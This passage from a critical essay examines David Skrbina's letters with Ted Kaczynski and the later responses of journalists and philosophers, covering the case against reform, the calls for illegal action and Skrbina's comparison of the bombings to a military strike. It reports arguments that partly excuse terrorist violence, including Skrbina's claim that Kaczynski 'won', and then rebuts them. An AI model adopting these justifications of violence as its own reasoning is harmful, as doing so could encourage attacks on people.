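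Kaczynski combines this with a principle he calls natural selection, which holds that the social groups whose traits best suit them to survive and spread are the ones that do. He admits that this is a tautology, but uses it to draw attention to competition, including the way weaker societies copy stronger ones. Skrbina and his colleague had offered democracy as an improvement people had made deliberately. Kaczynski replied that people had known about democracy since ancient Athens, but that it became dominant only when industrial democracies proved richer and stronger than their rivals.

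The land bridge is a good model for a technology that many rival groups can develop, because if one refuses, another will go ahead, but it works less well when the groups are few or can make an agreement. Kaczynski acknowledges both exceptions. He says that if the bridge had been open for only 50 or 100 years, one band's decision might have determined whether Columbus found anyone in the Americas. He also accepts that Western Europeans have made war among themselves disadvantageous by agreeing not to tolerate it, though he doubts that the rest of the world will manage to do the same.

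In the 2022 edition Kaczynski gives individuals a larger role, arguing that if any German dictator other than Hitler had been in power, the Second World War would not have been inevitable. This is consistent with his main thesis, since he had always said that individuals could change history without getting the result they wanted. In January 2004 he had listed for Skrbina only three ways, apart from modest reforms, that people can carry out their intentions for a whole society: prolonging the existing order, spreading it to new territory, or helping to break it down. Revolution, as he conceives it, needs only the last.

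### Bill Joy's warning

Skrbina sent Kaczynski "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could endanger humanity, and quoted a passage from the manifesto. Kaczynski had already read the essay. He found its information useful and thought a frightened "technophile" might help persuade others, but was otherwise unimpressed. Joy hoped scientists would adopt a strong ethical code and cited the Dalai Lama on love and compassion. Kaczynski wrote that Joy was "out of touch with reality" if he expected this kind of preaching to achieve anything.

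Kaczynski nevertheless relied on Joy's warnings in later letters. When Skrbina asked for evidence that the situation was urgent, Kaczynski named Joy and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation a 50 percent chance of surviving the century. Neither man called for revolution, so their warnings support his claim about the danger but not his remedy. Kaczynski was less alarmed than they were about the next few decades. In April 2005 he recalled the exaggerated predictions of disaster in the 1960s, and guessed that computers would match human intelligence significantly later than 2029.

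### Whether reform could work

Skrbina and his colleague argued that people restrict technology "as it becomes necessary". They thought that when a problem arises, a compromise generally reduces the harm to an acceptable level in the end. Their examples were slavery, political oppression, sanitation, and air and water pollution.

Kaczynski answered each one in November 2004. He wrote that slavery and political oppression lasted for thousands of years, and that it often took war or revolt to end them. He thought slavery disappeared from industrial countries mainly because it was inefficient, although he granted that abolitionists played a part. In his view, sanitation improved because epidemics harm the system as well as people. He said governments had dealt with the most visible kinds of pollution while global warming continued, and that its effects would last for centuries whatever anyone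 did.

On March 17, 2005, Kaczynski added a list of 17 reasons why reform will fail. Some are collective action problems. A person who gives up driving, for instance, suffers the inconvenience and changes nothing. Others concern shifting standards. People may become comfortable with conditions their ancestors would have found degrading, so a later generation's satisfaction would not prove that reform had worked. This is a serious objection to the "acceptable level" in Skrbina and his colleague's pattern, because the phrase doesn't specify who has to find the level acceptable.

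Kaczynski's central claim, that reform generally succeeds only where the system's interests coincide with those of human beings, is harder to test. He admits in a note that a reform may serve the system only because people would otherwise rebel, so almost any successful reform could count as being in the system's interest. He needs a way to identify that interest before he knows whether the reform succeeded.

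Kaczynski calls nuclear weapons "perhaps the star exhibit". Nearly everyone would be better off without them, yet he saw almost no progress towards eliminating them after 60 years. He is right that more countries had acquired them, but the world's stockpile had fallen by more than half since the mid-1980s, largely through agreements between Washington and Moscow. The remaining weapons could still destroy whole countries, so the example partly supports both sides.

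The colleague wanted proof "virtually beyond doubt" that revolution was necessary. Kaczynski rejected this standard because continued progress might lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of freedom, which he considered much worse than the likely results of a revolution. He also asked whether the Western democracies had met that standard before fighting the Second World War. He is right that people must sometimes act without certainty, but he also has to consider how likely a revolution is to succeed, since a failed one could cause enormous suffering and leave the dangers in place. Instead, he said that an unnecessary revolutionary movement would lose support once adequate reforms came. His example was American labour violence, though he later expressed doubt about his claim about it.

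### Illegal action

The letters contain no secret plans, as Skrbina assured readers, but Kaczynski stated his position openly. On September 18, 2004, he wrote, "I believe that illegal action will be indispensable." He envisaged a movement with separate legal and illegal parts but did not say what the illegal part should do. He explained that the prison would not have let him mail the letter if he had seemed to be inciting illegal acts.

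Kaczynski was more explicit in January 2005, when he went through seven points that Skrbina had apparently drawn up to summarise Kaczynski's views. One seems to have described the revolution as peaceful. Kaczynski replied that he had never said this and "certainly" did not believe it. He said he had only declined to discuss violence, so that the authorities would have no excuse to cut off his letters.

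Prison censorship explains why the letters lack detail, so the lack of detail isn't evidence that Kaczynski had renounced violence. Neither is the essay printed just before the letters, in which he repeatedly says that he means only legal protest. According to a note that follows, the rest of the essay was left out as unsuitable for the book. In the last printed letter, he asks whether the people who carry out and fund technological research are criminals and whether they should be punished. He doesn't answer, but his bombs had maimed a geneticist and a computer scientist in 1993.

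### An optimum level of technology

Skrbina stated his alternative most clearly in a sentence that Kaczynski quoted in January 2005: "we should seek optimum levels of technology and social order." This suggests that people could keep some technology and give up the rest. Skrbina later gave the same answer to the charge that critics of technology want everyone to live in caves. He was apparently trying a small reform of this kind himself, because Kaczynski mentioned his efforts to reduce computer use in schools. Kaczynski predicted "with 99.9% certainty" that these efforts would not succeed nationwide.

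Kaczynski compared the larger choice to a light switch. People can either let the system continue, in which case technology will eventually "swallow everything", or destroy it, in which case technology will find its own level. Either way, nobody gets to choose the level, so he thought it pointless to discuss which level would be best.

The comparison assumes that nothing lies between on and off, which is what Skrbina was questioning. Amish communities decide which machines to accept, although a larger country protects them and trades with them. To defend an optimum level of technology for a whole society, Skrbina would have to explain how that society could stay at that level while its rivals kept advancing. Kaczynski would have to show that no agreement among those rivals could ever work, and his own example of peace in Western Europe makes that difficult.

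## How journalists and philosophers responded

Journalists mostly wrote about Skrbina's relationship with Kaczynski. Their articles are useful evidence of what Skrbina did and how he explained it in public, but the journalists seldom tested Kaczynski's arguments. Two philosophers examined those arguments more closely. Peter Ludlow debated Skrbina in 2013, and Ole Martin Moen published a paper on Kaczynski's ethics in 2019.

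### Friend, agent or advocate

The 2010 Los Angeles Times article focuses on Parfrey and presents Skrbina as the professor who brought him the writings. Both men regarded the crimes as reprehensible and struggled at first with the morality of giving a murderer a wider audience, but they went ahead. Skrbina found Kaczynski's argument persuasive but did not expect "a big groundswell" around him.

The 2012 *Chronicle of Higher Education* profile describes a closer relationship, with Skrbina as something like a friend to Kaczynski, an intellectual sparring partner, a distributor of his writings to a private email list and "at times even an advocate for his anti-tech message". Helen Popkin of NBC News treats Skrbina as a self-appointed literary agent in *Tech vs. society*, which survives on a repost site called NBC News Clone. She writes that he was not seeking friendship and found Kaczynski prickly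 and difficult. The Seattle public radio station KUOW presented him as trying to revive some of Kaczynski's ideas "without the violence" in *Pen Pals With The Unabomber*, a notice for a programme that apparently aired in March 2013.

Skrbina could have been all of these things. The email list is the best evidence of his motives, because someone who only wanted to question Kaczynski had no need to circulate his writings. "Sparring partner" describes his role in the letters, and "advocate" describes his role in the introduction, provided it means that he advocated the case against technology and not the bombings. KUOW's notice is the least accurate, since it describes the two men exploring and updating Kaczynski's ideas together without mentioning that they disagreed about reform.

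Adam Keiper, editor of the *New Atlantis*, a journal about the implications of technology, judged the ideas most harshly. He told the Los Angeles Times that a serious publisher would have thrown the manifesto away because it was full of "rubbish claims" and juvenile philosophy. But he had read it in 1995 and only glanced at it again that day, and the article gives no example of such a claim. Skrbina said that people who focus on the disjointed style miss the argument, which does not answer Keiper's objection to the argument itself.

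The article presents the victims' side only through their lawyer, Steven Hirsch. He predicted that the auction of Kaczynski's papers would soon overtake the book and let people judge whether the ideas had merit. His clients stood to receive the auction proceeds, which gave him a reason to promote the papers. He said nothing about Skrbina.

Neither the Los Angeles Times nor NBC News quotes a victim, a victim's relative, a student of Skrbina's or anyone else at his university, so their views of the correspondence remain unknown. The closest source on students' views is the outline for the Charleston course, at another college, which requires students to identify and evaluate moral objections to reading Kaczynski but does not include their answers.

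### The debate with Peter Ludlow

Ludlow, then a philosophy professor at Northwestern University, debated Skrbina in March 2013 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, in a session titled "What Can We Learn From the Unabomber?" Popkin says the session was on a Friday. The Scholarly Kitchen's *SXSW Interactive* (2013), a blog post of March 14, describes the festival's technology programme as already over, so the day was probably March 8.

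Between 400 and 500 people, many of them from the technology industry, filled the room. Both speakers called themselves sceptics about technology, but Ludlow argued that people had nothing to learn from Kaczynski or the manifesto. He attacked Kaczynski's logic and credibility, mocked the manifesto's remarks about leftists, and compared Kaczynski to the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. He also said that the event had drawn more than five people only because Kaczynski "had killed a bunch of people".

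Popkin objected to the comparison with Dahmer, arguing that Kaczynski believed he was engaged in political action. She is right that this political motive gives people something to discuss, though it does not make his politics any better.

Dow describes Ludlow's alternative in *Technology's dark side is getting brighter*, though he did not attend the debate and admits that he may have mixed in some of his own opinions. By his account, Ludlow conceded that technology has a dark side but saw no advantage in limiting its use. Ludlow wanted ordinary users to take control of technology before powerful people used it to control them. Skrbina doubted that anyone could have technology's benefits without its harms.

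If Dow has this right, the two philosophers disagreed about technological autonomy. Kaczynski's thesis is about the long run, so a user who masters her privacy settings is not a counterexample. Ludlow would have to show that users can act together to change the direction of technology.

### Does attention reward violence?

Skrbina told Popkin that people are interested in Kaczynski because he is a killer, and a very intelligent one, but added that Kaczynski's ideas have a long history. He said that society has serious problems to discuss, and that if Kaczynski could be "one more cause to discuss those problems", people should take advantage of that.

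Ludlow's remark about the crowd suggests that the full room was part of what Kaczynski killed for. It doesn't show that Kaczynski is wrong, because people can discover a good argument for a bad reason. Skrbina's answer concerns killings that nobody can undo and doesn't address the next person with a cause and no audience. Someone planning an attack could be encouraged by Popkin's conclusion. She finds it "beyond uncomfortable to admit", but suggests that distracted Americans may need acts of violence to make them look up from their smartphones.

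In Skrbina's defence, a panel in 2013 arguably added little to the reward, since the *Washington Post* had printed the whole manifesto in 1995. But his appeal to history makes his position harder to defend, because if Plato, Butler and Ellul made many of these points without killing anyone, the festival could have discussed them instead. Skrbina needs to show that Kaczynski adds enough to be worth the risk.

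### The comparison with military killings

In October 2013 the literary magazine *The American Reader* published an article on Kaczynski by Thomas Campbell and Michael Lipkin. Skrbina's reply, *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, did not appear until March 2015, on a website called The Wildernist. Skrbina (2015) complains that Campbell and Lipkin dwell on Kaczynski's mental illness, social awkwardness and sexual insecurities. He quotes them as blaming the attacks on "torturous logic and naked personal resentment" and as writing that Kaczynski crossed over into "the principality of evil". He also objects that they treat the manifesto as a repetition of Ellul and of Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, and never give the title of Kaczynski's book.

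Skrbina answers the remarks about Kaczynski's personality as he had in the introduction, by saying they do not affect Kaczynski's ideas, but he first draws a comparison with a military attack. On October 4, 2013, an American military helicopter fired on five people near Jalalabad, Afghanistan, and killed them all. A NATO spokesman said initial reports indicated no civilian casualties, but local officials said all five were civilians and three were children.

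Skrbina points out that the strike killed more people in an instant than Kaczynski did in 17 years, yet hardly anyone protested. He asks why people accept killing by an institution but not by an individual. He says that whoever authorised the strike was probably an "anonymous, unelected, self-styled defender" of the American homeland, and he describes Kaczynski in almost the same words, as a defender who rationally perceived a grave threat to himself, nature and humanity.

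He then says that most people would accept that extreme circumstances may justify killing. He argues that the five Afghan deaths gained nothing, whereas Kaczynski's actions, "deplorable though they may have been", led directly to the release of the manifesto and forced the problem of technology into public view. He concludes that "in the end, we are appalled by Kaczynski—because he won."

Skrbina is right that people should judge killings by one standard, whoever commits them. But a reader can apply that standard and condemn both the helicopter attack and the bombings. The comparison does not make the bombings less wrong, so it does not answer Campbell and Lipkin's charge.

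The cases may also differ in ways that Skrbina doesn't discuss. If the crew believed they were firing at armed fighters, they made a terrible mistake, while Kaczynski chose civilians and meant to kill them. Skrbina admits that nobody yet knows all the circumstances, but in the next paragraph he calls the Afghan killings "utterly indefensible". Counting only deaths also understates Kaczynski's crimes, because it leaves out the people he injured and the bomb he put on an airliner in 1979, which could have killed everyone aboard if it had worked as intended.

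The claim about winning is the weakest part of the reply, since people are also appalled by Dahmer, who won nothing. When Skrbina credits the bombings with getting the manifesto published, he accepts the main premise of the objection that attention rewards violence. He doesn't say that the result justified the deaths. But he has just said that killing can sometimes be justified and that these killings achieved something, so he needs to explain why they were still wrong, and he only calls them deplorable.

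It is also doubtful that Kaczynski won. KUOW describes the attempt to draw attention to the manifesto as mostly a failure, because his shaggy appearance and tiny cabin distracted much of the press. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes climate science, put his face on billboards in Chicago beside the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" It soon withdrew them. An essay from The Society Pages, a sociology website, cites the billboards as a reminder of how useful Kaczynski was to some of his enemies. His fame brings readers to the manifesto but also gives opponents an easy way to discredit anyone who shares his worries.

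Skrbina defends Kaczynski's originality by saying that his treatment is "vastly different" from Ellul's and Mumford's and more up to date, but he gives no example. He also weakens his own case. In the introduction he had credited Kaczynski with being the first to call explicitly for revolution, but in the reply he credits Butler instead and calls Kaczynski "only the latest in a line of radical, rational thinkers".

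Skrbina's reply also goes further than his introduction in defending the argument for ending the system. He calls Kaczynski's conclusion "straightforward and rational" and supplies premises missing from the five steps. He says that the odds of success are slim but get worse the longer people wait, and that the choice is between "big, but survivable, pain now, or catastrophic pain later".

This is an improvement because readers can now see what they have to accept. But if the odds are slim, an attempt would most likely cause pain now without preventing the catastrophe later. Skrbina also writes that the problem is "not technology per se" but specific applications of it, which sounds like a reason to change those applications rather than bring down the whole system.

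### Moen's case against the violence

*The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) is the fullest philosophical criticism. Moen writes that Skrbina was the only academic philosopher who had previously discussed Kaczynski's ideas in any detail. He calls Skrbina "very sympathetic" to Kaczynski, citing the years of letters, the shared book and the phrase "a revolutionary for our time", but stresses that Skrbina does not endorse the calls for violence. This description is fair, but Moen does not examine Skrbina's own arguments, so the paper doesn't show how much of Kaczynski's case Skrbina accepts.

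Moen also sets *Technological Slavery* aside, partly because Kaczynski was dissatisfied with it. He adds that, as far as he can tell, Kaczynski's 2016 monograph *Anti-Tech Revolution* treats all the ideas in *Technological Slavery* in more detail. His paper therefore doesn't draw on the letters to Skrbina.

Unlike Skrbina, who relied mainly on free speech, Moen begins by warning that nobody should help make violence an effective way of spreading ideas. But Kaczynski's views are already widely known, partly through the television series *Manhunt: Unabomber*, and Moen thinks the worst outcome is for people to know them without ever hearing careful criticism. He also thinks some of Kaczynski's worries are worth discussing on their merits. He hopes that showing potential terrorists where an argument fails may discourage them more than condemnation and threats do, but he gives no evidence for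 this and admits that philosophers can play only a modest role.

Moen thinks the case for violence fails because it depends on values that Kaczynski neither states nor defends. His best example is disease. In the manifesto, Kaczynski grants that primitive people are powerless against disease, but says they can accept the risk stoically because it is no one's fault. Moen asks why modern people can't be equally stoic about their own problems. Kaczynski's only answer is that technology's harms are imposed on people. Moen replies that this might matter for assigning blame, but Kaczynski is supposed to be comparing how well people live.

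Kaczynski gives part of a better answer in his letters to Skrbina. He argues that people need control over important matters, so a hunter who can struggle against hunger may be better off than a worker who can do nothing about a nuclear accident. But this argument doesn't work for disease, because medicine has given people more control over it.

Moen finds a similar problem in the manifesto's argument about leaving society. Kaczynski admits that the law does not stop anyone from living in the wild, but he dismisses this freedom because the system grants it. Moen says that, by this reasoning, industrial society is at fault whether or not it allows people to leave.

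He exaggerates when he says that Kaczynski considers only technology's negative effects, since Kaczynski concedes in the manifesto that life expectancy has risen. But the explanation still fits, because Kaczynski gives that benefit almost no weight.

Moen then questions Kaczynski's prediction that a technological society will end either with humanity wiped out or with people living like domestic animals in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Moen finds no argument for limiting the possibilities to these two. The prediction also conflicts with Kaczynski's own view that no society can foresee its behaviour over any considerable time.

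Kaczynski thinks groups that limit their technology lose out to groups that don't. By that reasoning, his revolution would also have to end industry in every country at about the same time. He expects a collapse in the United States to disrupt the world's economy and give revolutionaries elsewhere their chance, but Moen doubts that such a cynical writer really believes the plan will work.

He therefore suggests that Kaczynski doesn't need to believe it. If industrial life contains almost nothing of value, people have nothing to lose by fighting it, and even a ruined world is better than any technological civilisation. Moen compares this to escaping from a concentration camp, which a prisoner may reasonably attempt even if she will probably fail.

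This is Moen's hypothesis, and the letters suggest a more moderate reading. Kaczynski warned Skrbina about human extinction, and people don't need unusual values to share that concern. But to justify a revolution on those grounds, Kaczynski would have to show that extinction is likely, that a revolution would probably prevent it and that nothing less drastic could. Moen's objections about prediction and coordination apply to that argument too.

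For less drastic solutions, Moen looks to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who defend human enhancement but share some of Kaczynski's worries about technological arms races. They propose research on threats to human survival, stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu also proposes more surveillance and "moral enhancement", meaning social or biological changes that would make people more cooperative. Kaczynski would regard this last proposal as the very disaster he fears, a system that engineers people to fit its needs. Moen concedes that it is hard to estimate how feasible these proposals are.

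### Separating the ideas from the crimes

Interest in Kaczynski revived in autumn 2026, when Netflix released the film *Unabomber*. *Unabomber review* (Staunton, 2026) says the film alternates between the hunt for Kaczynski and his time at Harvard as a teenager. *The True Story Behind Unabomber* (Wandermurem, 2026) also describes a film about his early life. Skrbina had complained for years about this interest in Kaczynski's biography, which does little to help anyone judge the manifesto.

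Sagar (2026) focuses on Kaczynski's ideas in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*. He ranks the manifesto among the most widely read political texts since *The Communist Manifesto*. He also reports that one of Kaczynski's letters spread online in November because its prediction that artificial intelligence would end human-centred mathematics seemed to be coming true. The murders are therefore not the only reason people read Kaczynski.

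Sagar's other, more troubling example is Luigi Mangione, who shot and killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. Sagar writes that Mangione had reviewed Kaczynski's ideas online that January. In his private journal, Mangione criticised Kaczynski for killing indiscriminately and favoured targeted assassinations. Sagar says that probably nobody will ever know how far Kaczynski directly influenced him. But Mangione had distinguished Kaczynski's ideas from his tactics, as Skrbina asks readers to do, and he objected to the choice of victims rather than to killing itself.

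According to a caption in the essay, something "has gone seriously wrong" with any worldview "only a few premises away" from the Unabomber's. This judgment is hasty, because a single premise can determine whether a worldview permits killing. Bostrom and Savulescu share several of Kaczynski's worries, and Skrbina shares most of his diagnosis, but none of them concludes that anyone should mail bombs. Critics should examine the premise that permits killing, which is roughly what Moen does.

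In *20 Years Later. A Look Back at the Unabomber Manifesto*, Barnett reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse like-minded environmental extremists and compares it with a white supremacist's calls for leaderless violence. If Barnett is right, reprinting the manifesto carries a risk that criticising it does not. Skrbina helped to publish Kaczynski and also raised objections to him, but readers of the book see those objections only through Kaczynski's replies.
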